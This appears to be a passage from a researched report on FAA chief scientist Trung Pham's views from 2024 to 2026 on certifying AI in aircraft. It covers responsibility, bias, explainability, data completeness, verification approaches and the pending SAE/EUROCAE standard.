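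*Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the FAA already had the legal power to govern AI in aircraft and air traffic control. However, the agency had gaps in its procedures, including software assurance and testing, and had trouble acquiring its own expertise. It did have Pham and had hired several certification specialists with AI experience, and it planned to start a support group for staff in 2024.

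Pham addressed the lack of detail by telling Adams that the FAA was preparing technical documents to expand on the roadmap's principles, drawing on its projects with industry and the research it had funded.

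## Public positions and present responsibilities, 2024 to 2026

Since the roadmap's release, Pham has explained on three main occasions how to assess AI in aircraft. He spoke in an RTCA webinar in August 2024, gave the interview to Adams late that year, and presented slides in Paris on 13 May 2025 at a workshop of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. The Paris talk, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (Pham, 2025), began with a disclaimer that it offered only an engineering perspective, meant to encourage conversation about safe use. The talk is therefore evidence of Pham's views and does not set FAA policy, though parts of it repeat the roadmap.

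### Who is responsible

Pham regards AI as an engineering component, which cannot share responsibility for a flight. He gave Adams the example of car navigation. A voice tells the driver to turn left, but the driver decides whether to turn and pays for the damage after an accident. Pham didn't want people to call the device a co-pilot and give it part of the blame. He expected AI to seem more human in future, perhaps as a hologram in the next seat, but said the pilot would still be responsible for operating the aircraft.

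The car is an easy case because the driver can ignore the voice. It is harder to hold a pilot responsible if software lands the aircraft and leaves the pilot no time to intervene. The FAA wrote in the roadmap that responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer as automation takes over human tasks. According to RTCA's *Webinar Taps FAA Chief Scientist for Perspective on Assuring Safety of AI/ML* (2024), Pham similarly said in the webinar that developers would always be responsible for their products. Neither statement settles how to divide the blame when a pilot was supposed to supervise the software.

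In Paris, Pham assigned responsibility for a machine-learned system to four groups:

- **Developers of the training software** are responsible for learning assurance, meaning confidence that the learning process works properly.
- **Developers of the neural network** are responsible for what it does and how it behaves.
- **Implementers** are responsible for the final software in the aircraft.
- **Applicants** are responsible for the safety of the whole aircraft.

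If a camera system puts the edge of a runway in the wrong place, the training program may have calculated errors incorrectly, or the network may never have learned to handle snow. An implementer may have rounded the weights too coarsely when fitting them onto the aircraft's computer. The applicant may also have failed to provide a backup. Pham's division of responsibilities helps locate such faults, but it leaves out who is responsible for the training data, which he described elsewhere in the slides as the major factor driving development.

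### Minimum performance and bias

Adams asked why the FAA had left ethics and bias out of the roadmap when EASA had included them in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*. Pham answered that President Biden's executive order on AI had given the wider questions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and that the FAA had authority only over aviation safety. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the limit on the FAA's authority does not depend on it.

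Pham saw an ethical problem in police image recognition software that identifies suspects less accurately in one ethnic group. An aircraft might use similar software to recognize airports, so that a pilot does not land at the wrong one in the same city. Pham asked Adams why anyone should care if that software treated Houston's Hobby airport differently from George Bush Intercontinental. In his view, an engineer cared whether it met the minimum performance needed for safety. He did not know whether the FAA had the authority to require equal recognition rates, and called the matter "an ongoing debate".

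The argument depends on how the FAA applies the minimum. In the following invented example, the software must identify the airport correctly on at least 99% of approaches:

| Airport | Approaches | Correct | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bush | 9,000 | 8,982 | 99.8% |
| Hobby | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |
| Both | 10,000 | 9,932 | 99.3% |

The software passes on average because Bush, the busier airport, counts for more in the average, but it is wrong on one approach in 20 at Hobby. If retraining raised Hobby's rate to 99.2%, the two airports would still differ, but both would meet the minimum and Pham's argument would hold. Pham did not tell Adams whether the minimum should apply to each airport or to the average. It has to apply to each, because good results at Bush don't help a crew landing at Hobby.

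By the same reasoning, some bias between people falls within the FAA's authority. In its roadmap, the FAA gave the example of a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnicities than for others. The designer must show that the monitor works for the entire community of pilots "without unfair advantages", which may require more than meeting a minimum standard. Pham's own examples in Paris included software that watches a pilot's face for fatigue, so aviation is closer to the police case than the airport comparison suggests.

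AIA, the trade association for American aerospace manufacturers, agrees with Pham that bias and discrimination are not aviation safety regulators' responsibility. A more defensible version is that the FAA can require adequate performance for every pilot and every airport, and leave differences above that level to others. Pham was less strict about this boundary in Paris, where he listed ethics, along with safety and trustworthiness, among the new considerations for a finished AI system.

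### Learned and learning AI

Pham told Adams that learned AI is "a lot easier to address" than learning AI, which he compared to adaptive control. Engineers often design a controller from a simplified model of a machine that is accurate only within a certain range. Adaptive controllers can work outside that range, but some fluctuate too much to be usable. Pham said the FAA therefore examines the rule such a controller uses to change its settings, and was trying to do the same with the learning algorithm in AI.

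In an invented example of such a rule, a controller's best setting is 10 and its present setting is 6. At each step, the controller changes the setting by *k* times the remaining gap. With *k* = 0.5, the setting moves from 6 to 8, then 9, then 9.5. With *k* = 2.5, it moves from 6 to 16, then 1, then 23.5. Each step multiplies the gap by (1 − *k*), so an engineer can prove that the gap shrinks whenever *k* is between 0 and 2, without testing every setting the controller might reach.

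A proof of this kind is much harder for a neural network. The network may have thousands of weights whose best values nobody knows, and how it changes depends on the data it receives in flight. Pham said the FAA's study of learning AI had reached "no clear conclusion yet".

As a middle course, a company can retrain a fixed model on the ground and install the new version. Evans reported in *Certifying the Future* (2025) that Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation hoped for periodic updates without full recertification. Durand said regulators and industry still had to define how this would work.

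### Explainability and data

In discussing explainability, Pham was more concerned with describing a model as a component than with explaining how it reached its answer, a common meaning of the term. He told Adams that without explainability, developers could not show a model's engineering characteristics or give a functional description of it. The company that puts the model into a larger system needs this information, much as it needs to know a sensor's range and accuracy. Pham first looked for it in the data.

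Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, list six characteristics that the FAA has described to industry:

- **Precision** is how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the data used to build it.
- **Behavior** is what the model does, both inside and outside its intended operating conditions.
- **Expected error** is a statistical measure of its error when it makes predictions.
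- **Level of confidence** is a statistical assessment of how good its output is.
- **Sensitivity** is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness** is whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The FAA expects an applicant to turn these into requirements and show that the deployed system meets them. For a runway detector, a sensitivity requirement might limit how far the detected edge can move when the image darkens slightly. EASA asks for more, since its definition of explainability calls for understandable information on how an application produces its results, in one form for engineers and another for users such as pilots. A model could meet all the FAA's requirements without anyone understanding how it works internally.

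Measurements are reliable only for conditions that the data represent. In Paris, Pham called for complete data across the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. If a runway detector must handle four kinds of weather, three levels of light and two runway surfaces, its data must cover 24 combinations. A developer could collect a million images and still have none of a concrete runway in snow at dusk. Real conditions also vary continuously, and the developer may have overlooked an important one. Pham admitted to Adams that "nobody knows how to assure that completeness requirement".

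Pham also warned that too many examples of one condition in the data can shift a model toward it. He said measurements on different scales can introduce bias too, for instance when altitudes in the tens of thousands outweigh angles of a few degrees, and that developers must protect the data from tampering so that the data can be audited later.

In his Paris slides, Pham also proposed using AI to analyze safety reports. A large language model would describe reports from different sources with the same set of keywords, and other software would group similar events and look for causes. Analysts could then build a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into an accident, and use it for early warnings. This use of AI carries less direct risk than AI in an aircraft, but the results would depend on which events people had reported, and events that often occur together do not necessarily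 cause one another.

### Whether the method of construction matters

Pham's most debatable claim in Paris was that verification of an aircraft system's hardware and software should not depend on how developers build them. Engineers divide the system into hardware and software items and give each its own requirements, which are the same however the item is built. For example, if a runway detector must find the runway's edge to within two meters, that limit applies whether the detector is a neural network or a hand-written program.

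Industry has made much the same argument. On the panel that Evans covered, Kyle Ford of the avionics company Collins Aerospace said his company verified a feature by its behavior and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". AIA wants regulators to judge AI by its role in the overall system and to set safety requirements no stricter than those for conventional systems with the same risk. Manufacturers have an interest in avoiding extra rules, but it is reasonable to ask for the same level of safety whatever the technology.

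Taken literally, however, Pham's claim conflicts with how the FAA approves ordinary software. Engineers cannot test a complex program in every situation, so development assurance also relies on evidence of how they built it. Pham writes in his own slides that applicants must comply with software development assurance.

Some tests also depend on how the software was built. Engineers check ordinary software partly by measuring how much of the code their tests have run, which reveals branches they have missed. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can give 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input uses all the neurons to some degree. Engineers can learn almost nothing from that result about whether the network is safe.

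The FAA's statements support part of this objection. The FAA conceded in the roadmap that designers cannot readily explain a learned model in the way conventional techniques assume. The FAA web page on Pham's discipline is weaker evidence, because its warning about traditional design assurance may apply only to learning AI, while the Paris examples can all use learned AI.

The FAA's first detailed case suggests a better rule, which is to keep the safety requirement the same and adapt the evidence to the technology. Collins built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a slower calculation. A pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function was at level D, where a failure has only minor effects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, even for this low-risk function Collins gave the FAA details of the network, its operating conditions, its training data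 and the training process, as well as test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance in an issue paper. Ford said the work with the FAA took more than a year.

EASA puts more weight on the development process. Its learning assurance extends development assurance to data collection and model training. Applicants must document both, test the model on independent data and estimate how well it will perform on new inputs. EASA will not initially accept machine-learned components at levels A or B. The FAA, by contrast, has objected that a draft international standard has too much emphasis on the process and too little on the deployed model.

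Both approaches have merit, because a careful process can still produce a poor model, and a model can pass its tests while containing a rare fault that better data would have prevented. They also differ less in practice than the dispute suggests, since EASA requires tests of the model and the FAA asks about data. But applicants may have to prepare two sets of evidence, which adds cost. Pham said in September 2024 that the FAA would work with EASA and other authorities toward accepting one another's design approvals.

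At another industry event, Pham stressed the need to modify existing regulations for the particular challenges of AI, according to RTCA. This goes further than the roadmap's position that existing regulations would probably be adequate for learned AI.

### Present duties and public appearances

The latest official FAA biography of Pham, updated on 27 February 2026, still lists the two research tasks originally assigned to the post. Much of his visible work is with companies, researchers and foreign regulators. By late 2024, he told Adams, his foreign contacts extended to Korea and the Middle East. He also invited companies that train pilots and mechanics to discuss their needs.

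Pham helped bring outside experts to an FAA technical meeting on AI in August 2025. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, thanked him for the invitation in their presentation there, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Agogino's *AI Verification Tools* (2025) presented NASA research on problems the FAA faces with AI.

Other appearances that year are less well documented. Flight Safety Foundation's *Practical Safety Implementations of Artificial Intelligence* lists Pham as a panelist at an Asia-Pacific safety summit. Baylor University's *Dr. Trung Pham visit from FAA*, posted on 26 September 2025, records a visit to the university but gives only a biography. It describes Pham as leading efforts to advance AI in aviation "with a clear path to certification", which is more ambitious than the FAA's own description.

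A brief search found no public talk by Pham in 2026. FAA and EASA's *FAA-EASA International Aviation Safety Conference* (2026), the agenda for a June meeting in Virginia, does not list him but lists the director of his office, Bruce DeCleene, in two sessions. No session was specifically about certifying AI. Pham may have given unpublicized talks, and much of a technical advisor's work takes place in private meetings.

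### Promised guidance and the joint standard

In the August 2024 webinar, Pham announced that the FAA would release technical concept papers "in the near future". RTCA reported that they would cover guidance for machine-learning software, model development, algorithm implementation, and worked examples related to standards such as DO-178C. Companies could have learned much of what the roadmap left out from these papers. A brief search in December 2026 found none of them.

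*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a July 2026 report from the FAA's technical center, applies the overarching properties to a system at the most demanding software level. Pham had proposed the same properties in his 2023 work plan, but no source found connects him to the report. Such research can inform a means of compliance, but an applicant cannot treat it as one that the FAA has accepted.

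The main hope for general guidance is the joint standard that SAE and the European body EUROCAE are writing, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its first edition covers only models trained on labeled examples and fixed before use, at level C or below. It excludes AI that keeps learning in use, as well as systems at levels A and B, whose failure would be most dangerous.

SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments from 1 August. At the time, the two organizations planned a second ballot in March 2026 and publication in June. A brief search found no confirmation that they had published the standard. EUROCAE lists June 2027 as the target for two other documents, one with supporting information and one on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and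 error.

Even after publication, the FAA would have to recognize the standard as an accepted means of compliance, as it did DO-178C, and would first have to resolve its objection about process. Until the FAA recognizes it, companies depend on issue papers.

### The air traffic program

The FAA's best-known AI work in 2026 concerns air traffic. In May, AIN's *FAA Eyeing AI, Machine Learning To Optimize Airspace, Scheduling* (2026) reported that the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, wanted to use AI to manage the flow of aircraft and reduce scheduling problems at busy airports. In September, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reported on an $875 million program to make the airspace more efficient. Critics said the program would not solve the larger problems of air traffic control.

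The sources found for this report do not connect Pham to this program. His 2023 plan included AI for the FAA's own work among its long-term goals, but the program began later, so the plan does not show that he has a role in it. His documented work concerns AI in aircraft, where the FAA judges companies' designs, whereas in air traffic control the agency uses the technology itself.
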